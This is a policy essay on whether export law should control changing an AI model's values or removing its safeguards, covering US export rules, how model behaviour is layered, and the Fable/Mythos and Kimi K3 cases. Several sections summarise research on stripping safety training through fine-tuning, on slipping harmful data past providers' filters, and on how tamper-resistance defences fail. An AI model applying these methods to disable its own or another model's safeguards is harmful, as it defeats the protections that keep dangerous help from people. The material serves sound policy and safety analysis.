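# Should the ability to reconfigure a model's values and safeguards be export-controlled?

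## Export controls and the ways a model's behaviour is set

An export control is a law that requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain foreign buyers. For AI, the United States has aimed these controls mainly at hardware, as Cremean observes in *AI Export Controls* (2025), and to a lesser extent at weights, the learned numbers that, together with an architecture, make up a working model. Neither kind of control distinguishes between two products that the American developer Anthropic released in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model at the same price. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and any customer may use it. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and organizations have to apply for it. Should export law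 control that difference itself, by requiring a licence to change what a model will refuse to do or to supply a version that refuses less?

### How an export control works

In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of dual-use items, which are civilian items that also have uses in war, terrorism or policing. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

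Five facts about a transaction decide what the EAR requires, according to BIS's *Part 732*, the chapter that walks exporters through the rest: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does. (The last fact catches people who finance or ship goods for a weapons project.)

A list-based control depends on the first two. The Commerce Control List describes items in technical terms and gives each a code and one or more reasons for control. The exporter finds the item's code, then checks those reasons against the destination in a table that BIS calls the Country Chart. An X in the relevant cell means that the export needs a licence, unless one of the regulations' standing exceptions applies. Gravity meters, which measure small variations in the Earth's pull, have the code 6A007 and are controlled for national security,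 missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons. Whether a gravity meter needs a licence therefore depends on what it is and which country it is going to, even if the buyer is a university geology department with a clean record.

An end-use control depends on what an item will be used for. *§ 744.2 Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* (eCFR) applies to any item subject to the EAR, listed or not. For most destinations, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the item will be used in nuclear explosives work, in a plant outside international inspection, or in certain stages of the fuel cycle, such as reprocessing. An ordinary, unlisted pump can be exported to a dairy without a licence, but needs one if the seller knows that it is for a reprocessing plant. Officials reviewing an application consider factors including whether the item suits its stated use, what assurances the buyer has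 given, and whether the buyer has diverted goods before. The standing exceptions that allow some listed items to be exported without a licence are generally not available under this rule.

A control list has to describe a product well enough for a seller to recognise it. An end-use rule can do without that description, but it depends on what the seller knows about the customer.

BIS's *§ 758.3 Responsibilities of parties to the transaction* makes the exporter responsible for determining whether a transaction needs a licence and for getting it, even if the exporter hires a freight agent. A foreign buyer can take on this responsibility, but only in writing and only in certain transactions. The licence requirement still applies if the exporter wrongly decides that no licence is needed. An exporter who is unsure about a product can ask BIS to classify it, and BIS must answer.

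BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* counts any transmission out of the United States as an export. It also covers deemed exports, meaning the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, such as a foreign engineer who reads such code in California. The law treats this release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The definition of a deemed export excludes object code, the form of a program that a machine executes and that people can hardly read.

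BIS can also tell a single company, through an "is-informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. The nuclear rule provides for such notices and lets officials give them orally if a signed version follows within two working days. A BIS rule on military-intelligence uses has a similar clause. The Commerce Department cited that rule in June 2026 when it imposed a licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the predecessors of the pair described above.

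Much software falls outside export controls because it is public. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified software and technology from the EAR once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting it on a public website is enough. The section makes exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a machine tool can use directly to produce a gun or its frame. Americans who support a foreign weapons project also remain answerable for that support, even if everything they send is public.

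### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Many other states run similar systems and draw much of their lists from the Wassenaar Arrangement. This is an agreement among 42 states, by the Arms Control Association's count, on common control lists for arms and dual-use goods. Its members review the lists periodically, and in 2013 they added entries on intrusion software, which evades a computer's protections to take data or alter how programs run.

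The Wassenaar lists have no legal force by themselves. A World Trade Organization account describes the Arrangement's decisions as consensual and politically binding, so a government that ignores one may embarrass itself but breaks no treaty. The Arrangement leaves every measure to national legislation and discretion. A company obeys the law of the state it exports from, and may ship as before until that law contains the new entry. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* makes the same point and adds that the lists have force in Israel, which is not a member, because Israeli export law refers to them.

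International decisions on export controls take time to enter domestic law. In September 2026 the European Commission updated the EU's list of dual-use goods, adding some advanced computing chips among other items. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the changes aligned the list with decisions that Wassenaar and two similar groups made in 2025.

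### What makes a model behave as it does

Who can change a model's behaviour depends first on who holds its weights. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and customers use it over the internet. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes customers sending prompts and receiving answers without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model.

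The same model can be both closed and open-weight. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the full weights by 27 July, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Even at half a byte each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a personal computer's memory can hold, so people who are allowed to download the model may still be unable to run it. Many users of open-weight models never download the weights and instead pay a company to run the model for them. That company has the same powers over its customers' access as the provider of a closed model.

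The behaviour itself comes from several layers, which a developer adds at different times.

In **main training**, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, adjusting the weights slightly after each attempt. The model gets most of its knowledge and skill from this stage, including whatever the documents contained about finding flaws in software or growing viruses. It does not get a settled policy about whom to help. After this stage alone, a model may answer a dangerous question or continue with a list of similar questions, since either is a plausible continuation of the text.

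Only the provider of a hosted model can alter this layer, by choosing different documents or training for longer. Publishing the weights gives outsiders less control over this layer than over the others. Anyone who has the weights can continue the training on more text, but starting again with a different collection of documents requires the data and computing power of a large laboratory.

**Later training.** The developer then trains the same weights on a much smaller body of material. Some of it is written examples of good answers, including refusals. In another common method, the model produces several answers to a question, human raters or a second AI system score them, and further training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use this stage to try to instil what they call values, such as honesty or an unwillingness to help with weapons. The resulting changes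 are spread across the same weights that encode the model's knowledge of chemistry and grammar, so there is no separate file of refusals that someone could lock or inspect.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. It can add or remove refusals. Customers of a hosted model can fine-tune it only if the provider sells this as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the provider runs the training on its own machines. The provider can read the examples and reject the job, and it keeps the resulting weights. If a model's weights are public, anyone with a copy and enough computing power can fine-tune it on anything without anyone's permission.

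**Instructions at the time of use** change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Before a user types anything, the model usually receives a system prompt, a block of text that sets out what role to play, which subjects to avoid and how to treat requests. The effect lasts only while that text is in the model's input. On a hosted service, the provider can write some of these instructions, a business that builds a product on the model writes others, and the user's requests come last. Developers typically train their models to give the earlier instructions more authority, but this doesn't always work.

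Someone who runs an open-weight model writes all of it. Moonshot in effect leaves this job to users of Kimi K3. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot warns in its release notes that the model may make unexpected decisions when a request is ambiguous, and advises users to set explicit limits where an application needs it to stay within bounds.

The last group of safeguards sits outside the model. Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement for Fable 5 describes one such arrangement in unusual detail. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check traffic for signs of misuse. If they flag a request that concerns cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (the mass collection of a model's answers to train a competing one), a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious, accepting that they would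 flag some harmless requests, and reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began to keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms, to look for attacks spread over many requests.

Because these layers sit outside the weights, a provider can set them differently for each customer. Mythos 5 was Fable 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies. Anthropic planned the reverse for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. *Same model, different safeguards*, by Nachez, describes the safeguards as a configuration that Anthropic applies when the model runs. When the British and American government AI testing institutes compared Kimi K3 with closed American models in July 2026, they ran the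 closed models with system-level safeguards off to measure those models' maximum capabilities.

A developer may publish a classifier with a model's weights, but whoever runs the downloaded model decides whether to use it. The developer can't see their requests and has no account to suspend. A provider can cut off a hosted model everywhere within days, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the June letter, but a developer can't disable copies of published weights.

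## What a control on customization would cover, and the argument for it

A licence requirement has to attach to something. "Customization" covers several kinds of transaction, and a rule written for one of them can miss the others. There are four candidates for control:

- (a) **The weights.** The controlled act is sending or releasing a copy of them to a foreign person, whatever the model will or won't refuse.
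- (b) **Access to fine-tuning.** The supplier either trains the model on examples that the customer uploads, or lends experts who help the customer to do the training. The customer may never receive weights from the supplier.
- (c) **Tools and know-how for safeguard removal.** These are programs, sets of training examples and instructions whose purpose is to disable refusals or filters. Their supplier need not touch a model at all.
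- (d) **A model supplied with its safeguards already off or reduced.** The customer gets the finished result, as a download or as a hosted service, and changes nothing.

Suppose a foreign security company wants a model that will write working attack code. It downloads a Chinese open-weight model and hires a consultancy in California. The consultancy's engineers advise, over video calls, on which examples to collect and how to set up the training, and the company runs the training on its own machines with ordinary software. This case falls only under (b), because the consultancy has sent no weights, removal tool or finished model.

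Small changes move the deal from one heading to another, even though the company ends up with a model that writes attack code in each case. If the consultancy only emails a ready-made set of examples and a script that strips out refusals, the deal falls under (c). If the company instead opens an account with an American provider, which switches off its cyber classifiers for that account, the deal falls under (d). The weights stay on the provider's servers and nobody fine-tunes anything. If the consultancy does the training in California and sends back the new weights, (a), (b) and (d) all apply.

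American rules have come close to (b) once. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025, since rescinded, put the weights of the most advanced closed models under control. BIS also warned cloud companies about helping to train such a model for a business headquartered outside a list of favoured destinations. The cloud company was to ask whether the customer meant to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. BIS was worried that weights might leave the country through the training service. Because the check covered only export, a customer who wanted refusals removed but was content to leave the weights where they were would have passed it.

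A transaction under (d) can take place inside one office. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that the models AI companies use internally may lack the guardrails of the public versions, and that many of the companies' engineers are foreign nationals. The article focuses on model outputs, since a schematic for a missile guidance system is controlled information whether an engineer or a model produced it. Controlling outputs is a separate problem from controlling customization, because a rule on outputs would apply to a fully safeguarded model that gave a forbidden answer but not to an unsafeguarded model that nobody had yet asked for one.

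### Changing values and removing safeguards

Changing a model's values alters the defaults in its answers, such as which country's law it assumes or how it describes a disputed border. Removing safeguards alters what the model refuses or what a filter blocks. Fine-tuning can do either, so finding out which one a customer has bought requires comparing the model's behaviour before and after.

A ministry of religious affairs might tune a model to answer inheritance questions by the country's religious law and to stop recommending wine. This changes the model's values and makes it refuse slightly more than before. A control on safeguard removal should not cover this. But *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning even on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. The ministry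 might therefore unintentionally make the model more likely to discuss nerve agents. It would need no licence under a rule based on the customer's purpose, but it may need one under a rule based on the effect of the tuning, and the supplier would have to test every model it tunes to find out whether a licence is required.

Customization for censorship is harder to control. An interior ministry might want a model that won't discuss a banned party and that steers users towards the official account of an election. This adds refusals, so a rule about removing them wouldn't cover it. A rule about values could, but officials would then have to decide which foreign defaults are unacceptable. Deciding whether a model's account of an election is slanted is a political judgement, unlike testing whether it will write a working exploit, which a laboratory can do.

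A foreign ministry might ask for fewer refusals because the standard model keeps declining to help its staff translate extremist propaganda, read captured weapons manuals and take apart malicious software that arrives in embassy email. Granting the request would mean removing safeguards, but the purpose may be wholly defensive. The US government has made similar demands. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in response to the company's efforts to limit how its technology is used. At around the same time, it proposed contract terms that would give it free rein over the AI tools it buys. A request for fewer refusals is therefore poor evidence of bad intent. Regulators should instead consider who is asking and for what purpose, as they would under an end-use control.

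Some military tuning changes neither a model's values nor its safeguards. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) describes AI companies working with armed forces to fine-tune commercial models on military data. The aim is to make a model better at a battlefield task that it may never have refused. A control on customization would miss this work too, unless its drafters extended it to cover improvements in skill.

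A workable rule would be narrow. It could name certain kinds of dangerous help, such as writing exploits or designing pathogens, and control changes that make a model more likely to give that help. A rule about the rest of a model's character would be much harder to write.

### Definitions that look past safeguards

American officials and legislators have twice written legal definitions that treat a dangerous model as equally dangerous with or without safeguards.

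In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023). It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit," high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Models met the definition "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards".

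Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security explained the order's wording in the center's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). Training a large model could cost tens of millions of dollars, but modifying it afterwards might cost a few hundred, and a user could easily train away its refusals. The order required developers to report their training plans, how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests, but they needed no approval to release a model. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 successor, Executive Order 14409, which creates a category of "covered frontier models" for voluntary oversight but does not require licenses.

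The other definition was in the U.S. Congress' *ENFORCE Act* (2024), a bill that Representative Michael McCaul and three colleagues introduced in May. The bill used much of the order's wording but loosened it. A model qualified if it "could foreseeably be modified" to do dangerous things, whereas the order had required that the change be easy. The bill dropped the minimum number of parameters and counted help to experts in making weapons as well as help to novices. A model could also qualify merely by resembling others in which such abilities had emerged unexpectedly. This definition was to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own, within a year.

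The bill also carried more legal force than the order. It would have let the President require Americans, wherever they were, to get a licence to export a covered system or provide services relating to one. The power over services could have reached the Californian consultancy, because the definition of covered systems wasn't limited to American ones. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) argued that BIS had no clear authority over AI systems, so a leading American company could sell its most powerful one to China without even applying for a licence. The bill is now defunct, but BIS used the 2018 Act to put weights under control in January 2025, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that the later rescission left that authority intact.

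Both definitions fit badly with a control on customization, which assumes that safeguards reduce the danger enough to be worth protecting. If a model is equally dangerous with its safeguards on, then Fable and Mythos are the same item, and an exporter gains nothing by shipping the version with safeguards. The natural remedy is then to control the model itself.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of where AI rules can be applied, finds that someone who can retrain a model's weights can remove the safeguards inside them, but not those on the provider's side unless they also control the platform. The definitions of 2023 and 2024 may therefore suit a downloaded model, while the case for controlling customization may be stronger for a hosted one.

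### Who has argued for such a control

No proposal for a control-list entry on fine-tuning or safeguard removal has come to light. Several writers have come close and then turned elsewhere.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, comes closest to arguing for such a control. Gomes argues that limits on distributing weights are misdirected, because fine-tuning can also strip refusals from hosted models wherever the provider sells fine-tuning. European guidance has a related gap. Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification is significant, and removing refusals takes too little computing to qualify. Rather than a control on fine-tuning, the paper recommends hardware controls, including limits on unverified computing jobs and chips that record training runs.

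Khlaaf and her co-authors also think controls on weights miss what matters, but they would restrict data. They want developers to remove personal information from the training data of commercial models, and they suggest export limits on data that supports military surveillance and targeting. Hoefer (2025), in *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul*, reports one argument for tighter rules, the fear that adversaries could fine-tune American models for malicious ends. Hoefer prefers controls on high-risk uses, with exemptions for academic work and for open-source development under defined safeguards. The US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it wanted the government to be able to act later.

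China's draft controls of October 2026 cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), exclude access through programming interfaces. A commentary linked to Chinese state media, carried by 华尔街见闻 under a title meaning roughly "What is the 'Chinese AI ban' about?", lists the main concerns as sensitive training data, sensitive uses and computing infrastructure. Agent technology above a certain performance level would need a licence, but the same technology built mainly for defence or critical infrastructure would be banned from export. The intended use therefore affects how strict the rule is, but the commentary does not mention what the model refuses to do.

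### The argument in five premises

The case for a control on customization therefore has to be assembled from parts. It needs five premises:

1. Safeguards prevent harm that the bare weights would permit.
2. People who want the safeguards gone depend on a supplier whom the law reaches.
3. A rule can define the controlled act without catching ordinary adaptation and research.
4. Suppliers and officials can identify the customers to refuse.
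5. A refused customer has no ready substitute.

If all five are true, a licence requirement keeps dangerous help from people who would otherwise get it, without burdening everyone else too much. If some are only partly true, the control may only delay some buyers or leave them with a worse model, but it may still be worth having if it is cheap to run.

The case for premise 1 is that a model's dangerous knowledge stays in its weights after the developer has trained it to refuse, so refusals and filters are what keep users from that knowledge. But these safeguards don't always work. The Just Security article describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute and a specialist in arms export rules asked public models from four leading American developers straightforward questions, without using tricks. Every model gave information that probably counted as controlled defence data in at least one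 category of weapon. If a model already answers with its safeguards in place, removing them adds little. However, the testers did not build anything to check the answers, and they kept the categories secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the questions fell in the areas that developers guard most closely.

Premise 2 looks strong for a hosted model, because only Anthropic can remove the classifiers from Fable, and Anthropic is an American company with a great deal to lose. The premise looks weak for a downloaded model, whose owner needs nobody's permission. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model for under $200 of computing. The premise is weaker still for public removal tools, because the published exclusion already leaves most of them outside the EAR. Expert help falls somewhere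 in between, and the importance of that help depends on how much skill removal takes.

A rule might describe the forbidden act well enough (premise 3) by defining it as any change that makes a model help with a listed task it used to refuse. That would exclude a bank that tunes a model on its own paperwork, unless the tuning also weakened the model's refusals, a side effect that Qi and colleagues showed can occur. The rule would also cover researchers who switch safeguards off to test models for dangerous abilities, as the British and American institutes did in July 2026, because technically they are doing what an attacker would do.

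The evidence for premise 4 is mixed. A hosted provider can make buyers apply, as Anthropic does for Mythos. The government can also work from a list, as in the Commerce Department's eased order on Mythos 5, which, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, removed the licence requirement for named organizations and their foreign employees. But Just Security stresses that users can falsify their location and hide who they are. Checking a few hundred applicants for a restricted model is feasible, but it would be far more work to check everyone who might want to fine-tune an ordinary one. A determined buyer can also use a front company.

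The last premise holds to the extent that American hosted models are better than anything a refused customer can get elsewhere. The obvious objection is that such customers can turn to open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Gomes counts more than two million public models on the hosting site Hugging Face by 2025, many already modified by users, and warns that people shut out of supervised services move to places with less oversight. That warning is based on chip smuggling and office workers' use of forbidden chatbots, so applying it to people seeking fine-tuning is an inference, though a reasonable one. US law already gives the objection some weight by allowing BIS to relax a control on an item when comparable ones are available abroad.

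### The human rights rationale

The harms discussed so far are to the exporting country and its allies, from a hostile state, a criminal group or a terrorist. Countries controlled spyware exports because of a different concern. Companies had sold governments software for breaking into phones and computers, and some of those governments used it against journalists and dissidents at home.

If the aim is to protect human rights, sales to friendly governments can also be a concern, and so can changes other than removing safeguards. The five premises apply much as before when a police ministry pays to remove a model's refusal to identify protesters from photographs. But a ministry that wants censorship is paying for extra refusals, which a control on safeguard removal would not cover. Such a control would also miss the surveillance that concerns Khlaaf and colleagues, where the danger comes from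 personal data already inside commercial models and from tuning that makes them better at finding people. A rule written to protect human rights would therefore have to depend more on the buyer and the use than on the safeguards.

Two of the premises become easier to meet. The typical buyer is a state agency that signs a contract, so the supplier usually knows who it is. Substitutes also matter less. A security control fails if the buyer just goes to another seller, but a government may refuse to let its own companies take part in repression even when it knows the buyer will find someone else.

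## How easily safeguards can be removed, and what resists removal

Three of the five premises rest on technical facts. They are that safeguards prevent harm, that people who want them removed need a supplier, and that a refused customer lacks a good substitute. The evidence on all three differs between a model that stays on its developer's servers and one that anybody can download.

### What removal costs

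The best-known results date from 2023, including Lermen and colleagues' removal of safety training for under $200. That year, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Zhan and colleagues removed protections from a closed model through its provider's fine-tuning service.

Later work has covered many more models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tampered with 21 open-weight models in nine ways. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model, including five with special defences, scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it. Most of the models were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but a few runs on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

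The condition about general knowledge matters because removing safeguards carelessly can ruin a model. When the team dropped the condition, one model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. It agreed to harmful requests but had become much worse at answering questions. An expert who could avoid this damage could sell that service, as the Californian consultancy offered to do in the earlier example. But most customers wouldn't need the consultancy, because they could download a model that someone else had already modified. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point to thousands of models on Hugging Face whose makers have stripped out the safeguards. Hundreds are versions of gpt-oss, the open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025.

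OpenAI seems to have expected this. It fine-tuned a version of gpt-oss for malicious tasks, and released the original model after judging that this version was not substantially more dangerous than other available models.

Some open-weight models have hardly any safeguards to remove, at least against hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several in 2026, and its report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that safeguards barely interfered with the tests. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, so the testers asked again. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also examined Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

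For these models, the premise that safeguards prevent harm is close to false when it comes to hacking. The premise seems stronger for the American closed models. The two institutes switched off those models' system-level safeguards to reduce refusals, which is indirect evidence that the safeguards normally block some requests.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but does not account for what someone might later do to the weights. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) proposed training meant to make harmful adaptation require so much data or computing that an attacker might as well train a new model from scratch.

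The developer rehearses the attack in advance:

1. It takes a copy of the model and fine-tunes the copy briefly on a harmful task, as an attacker would.
2. It measures how good the copy has become at that task.
3. It returns to the original weights and adjusts them slightly, in whatever direction would have made the attack work less well.
4. It also corrects for any loss of skill at ordinary tasks, because otherwise the easiest way to defeat the attacker is to make the model useless.
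5. It repeats this many times. The hope is that the weights end up somewhere from which harmful training makes slow progress.

Henderson and colleagues tested the idea on a small language model. They largely prevented it from being retrained to identify people's gender, while preserving its ability to classify their professions. A simpler method that did not simulate the attack did little to make this retraining harder.

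The idea has fared badly on larger models. Hossain and colleagues tested its best-known descendant, TAR, which lowered the worst harmfulness score of one Llama model from 0.88 to 0.76. But the defended model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test before anyone had attacked it, against 45% for the ordinary version, though part of the drop came from the model ignoring the required answer format. The team also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. An earlier review by Casper and colleagues found that developers often reported that such defences survived thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, while outside testers could confirm several hundred at most.

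A defence of this kind is trained against attacks that its developer simulates, and someone who holds the weights can use a stronger one. Results improved when Hossain and colleagues weakened the attack by using less training and far fewer harmful examples. A defence called Booster then cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but another model's score only fell to 0.41. Someone who has downloaded a model has no reason to limit an attack in this way. A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service may have to, because the provider reads the examples and can limit the length of the training. Tamper-resistant training may therefore be more useful for hosted models than for the open-weight models it was designed for.

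### Leaving dangerous material out

To get past a refusal, an attacker only has to change whether the model outputs material it has already learned. If the model never learned the material, the attacker has to teach it to the model.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove certain kinds of biology. The filter first searched every document for terms typical of research that could help a bioweapons maker, and passed the more than 90% of documents that had too few to need a closer look. A small classifier then decided which of the rest to discard, so that harmless texts that mentioned pathogens could stay. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word search had caught, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The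 two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects and much worse on the sensitive biology. That gap in their knowledge lasted through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Safeguards that developers add after main training had failed more than ten times sooner.

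Harmless fine-tuning didn't bring the knowledge back either. Circuit breaking, one of the added safeguards in the comparison, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It quickly stopped working after the team trained the model on unrelated encyclopedia articles. A customer like the religious affairs ministry in the earlier example might accidentally weaken a model's refusals, but it could not accidentally teach the model virology it had never learned.

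This evidence has several limits. The heaviest attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, perhaps a hundred dollars of rented computing, and a state laboratory could spend far more. It would still have to find the right texts, whereas removing a refusal takes no knowledge of biology. The test used multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge related to bioweapons, not the ability to make a weapon. The filtered models could also use the missing information when someone included it in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped with that, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

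O'Brien and colleagues see a possible use for this last weakness. A provider of a hosted model could leave dangerous material out of training and keep it in a separate database that the model consults only when serving trusted users. Regulators could then require a licence for access to that database, which is much easier to describe than a change in how readily a model helps. For a downloaded model, the equivalent would be a control on the data left out of training. A rule about removing safeguards would not obviously cover someone who supplied that data, because teaching a model something new does not remove anything from it.

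### Moonshot's attempt with hacking

Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. The company did not want to release open weights that pushed the frontier of hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Maier explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that the model had been getting better at exploiting software flaws as its training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it to do so. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the later stage of training, where a model practises tasks and earns rewards. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

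Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%, while the previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%.

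Without the cuts, Moonshot's new training would have raised the score by about 57 points. The cuts reduced that gain by fewer than 10 points, or about a sixth.

Filtering probably worked much better in biology partly because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. A model that can find its way around a large program and work out why it crashes has already learned much of what an attacker needs, and Moonshot wanted to keep those skills. A fact about how a particular virus spreads is easier to separate from the rest of biology. Moonshot also started late, while O'Brien and colleagues started with untrained models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so whatever K3 had already learned about security was still there.

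Anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro can train it on security material again, and it has little ability to regain because it already solves 81% of the tasks. Filtering training data may therefore help keep open-weight models from assisting with bioweapons, where the dangerous knowledge is specialised, but it has done much less against hacking. Anthropic uses cyber classifiers to guard against hacking, though with the Mythos models prevention depends partly on the customer's good faith.

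### Screening fine-tuning jobs

The provider of a hosted model can intervene at three points when a customer uploads examples for fine-tuning. Before training, it can filter the examples and reject the job. During training, it can mix in examples that reinforce refusals, or adjust the process so that the model drifts less from its original behaviour. Afterwards, it can repair the tuned model with more safety training or small edits to the weights. The last two interventions depend on running the training, as Hossain and colleagues point out, so the developer of a downloaded model cannot impose them.

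Determined customers can get past the first check, the provider's filter on uploaded training data. Researchers have produced data that passed these filters and still made models behave harmfully. Harmless fine-tuning also raised harmfulness scores in *TamperBench*, so honest customers can make a model more harmful by accident. Only a test of the tuned model will catch that, because the data contains nothing harmful for a filter to find.

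But screening does not have to work the first time. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that a provider can detect an attack made through its fine-tuning service and withdraw access. If the provider also runs classifiers outside the model, a customer who has trained away every refusal still has to get past them. A licensing rule could require providers to test tuned models and keep records, most of which a careful provider could already do.

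A customer can also try to get a hosted model to help by wording requests cleverly, without fine-tuning it. A control on customization would not address this.

### What a refused customer could use instead

Suppose an American provider can't get an export licence, so it refuses to switch off its cyber safeguards for a foreign company. How much worse off would the company be if it used the best open-weight model instead?

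The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came close to answering this question for July 2026. AISI and CAISI gave K3 two main tests and compared it with leading American models and with GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at hacking until then. The first test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs embedded in web pages, and gives credit for each stage from triggering the flaw to taking control. The second, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

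| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited all the way to running the attacker's code | 0 of 41 | None | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in the network attack, on average | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench overall, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 finished the entire network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven out of ten. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so K3's success means it can break into a small, badly protected company once someone has given it a way in.

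Woodward and Rogoyski rightly warn that results obtained with the safeguards off do not describe the closed models as the public gets them. For export control, however, this comparison is more useful. A customer refused under export controls loses the American model without its safeguards but can still get K3. The institutes compared these two options, and the difference between them was large in July 2026.

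It was unlikely to last. A separate AISI study measured how long after a closed model of similar hacking ability each open-weight model was released. The gap was four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The study could not establish whether open-weight models would match the sudden improvement that AISI saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

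Open-weight models were also cheaper. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about seventy times for the price of one attempt with Claude.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, also found K3 clearly better than GLM-5.2. K3 hacked more reliably over long tasks, but it had no confirmed successes on the hardest set of problems.

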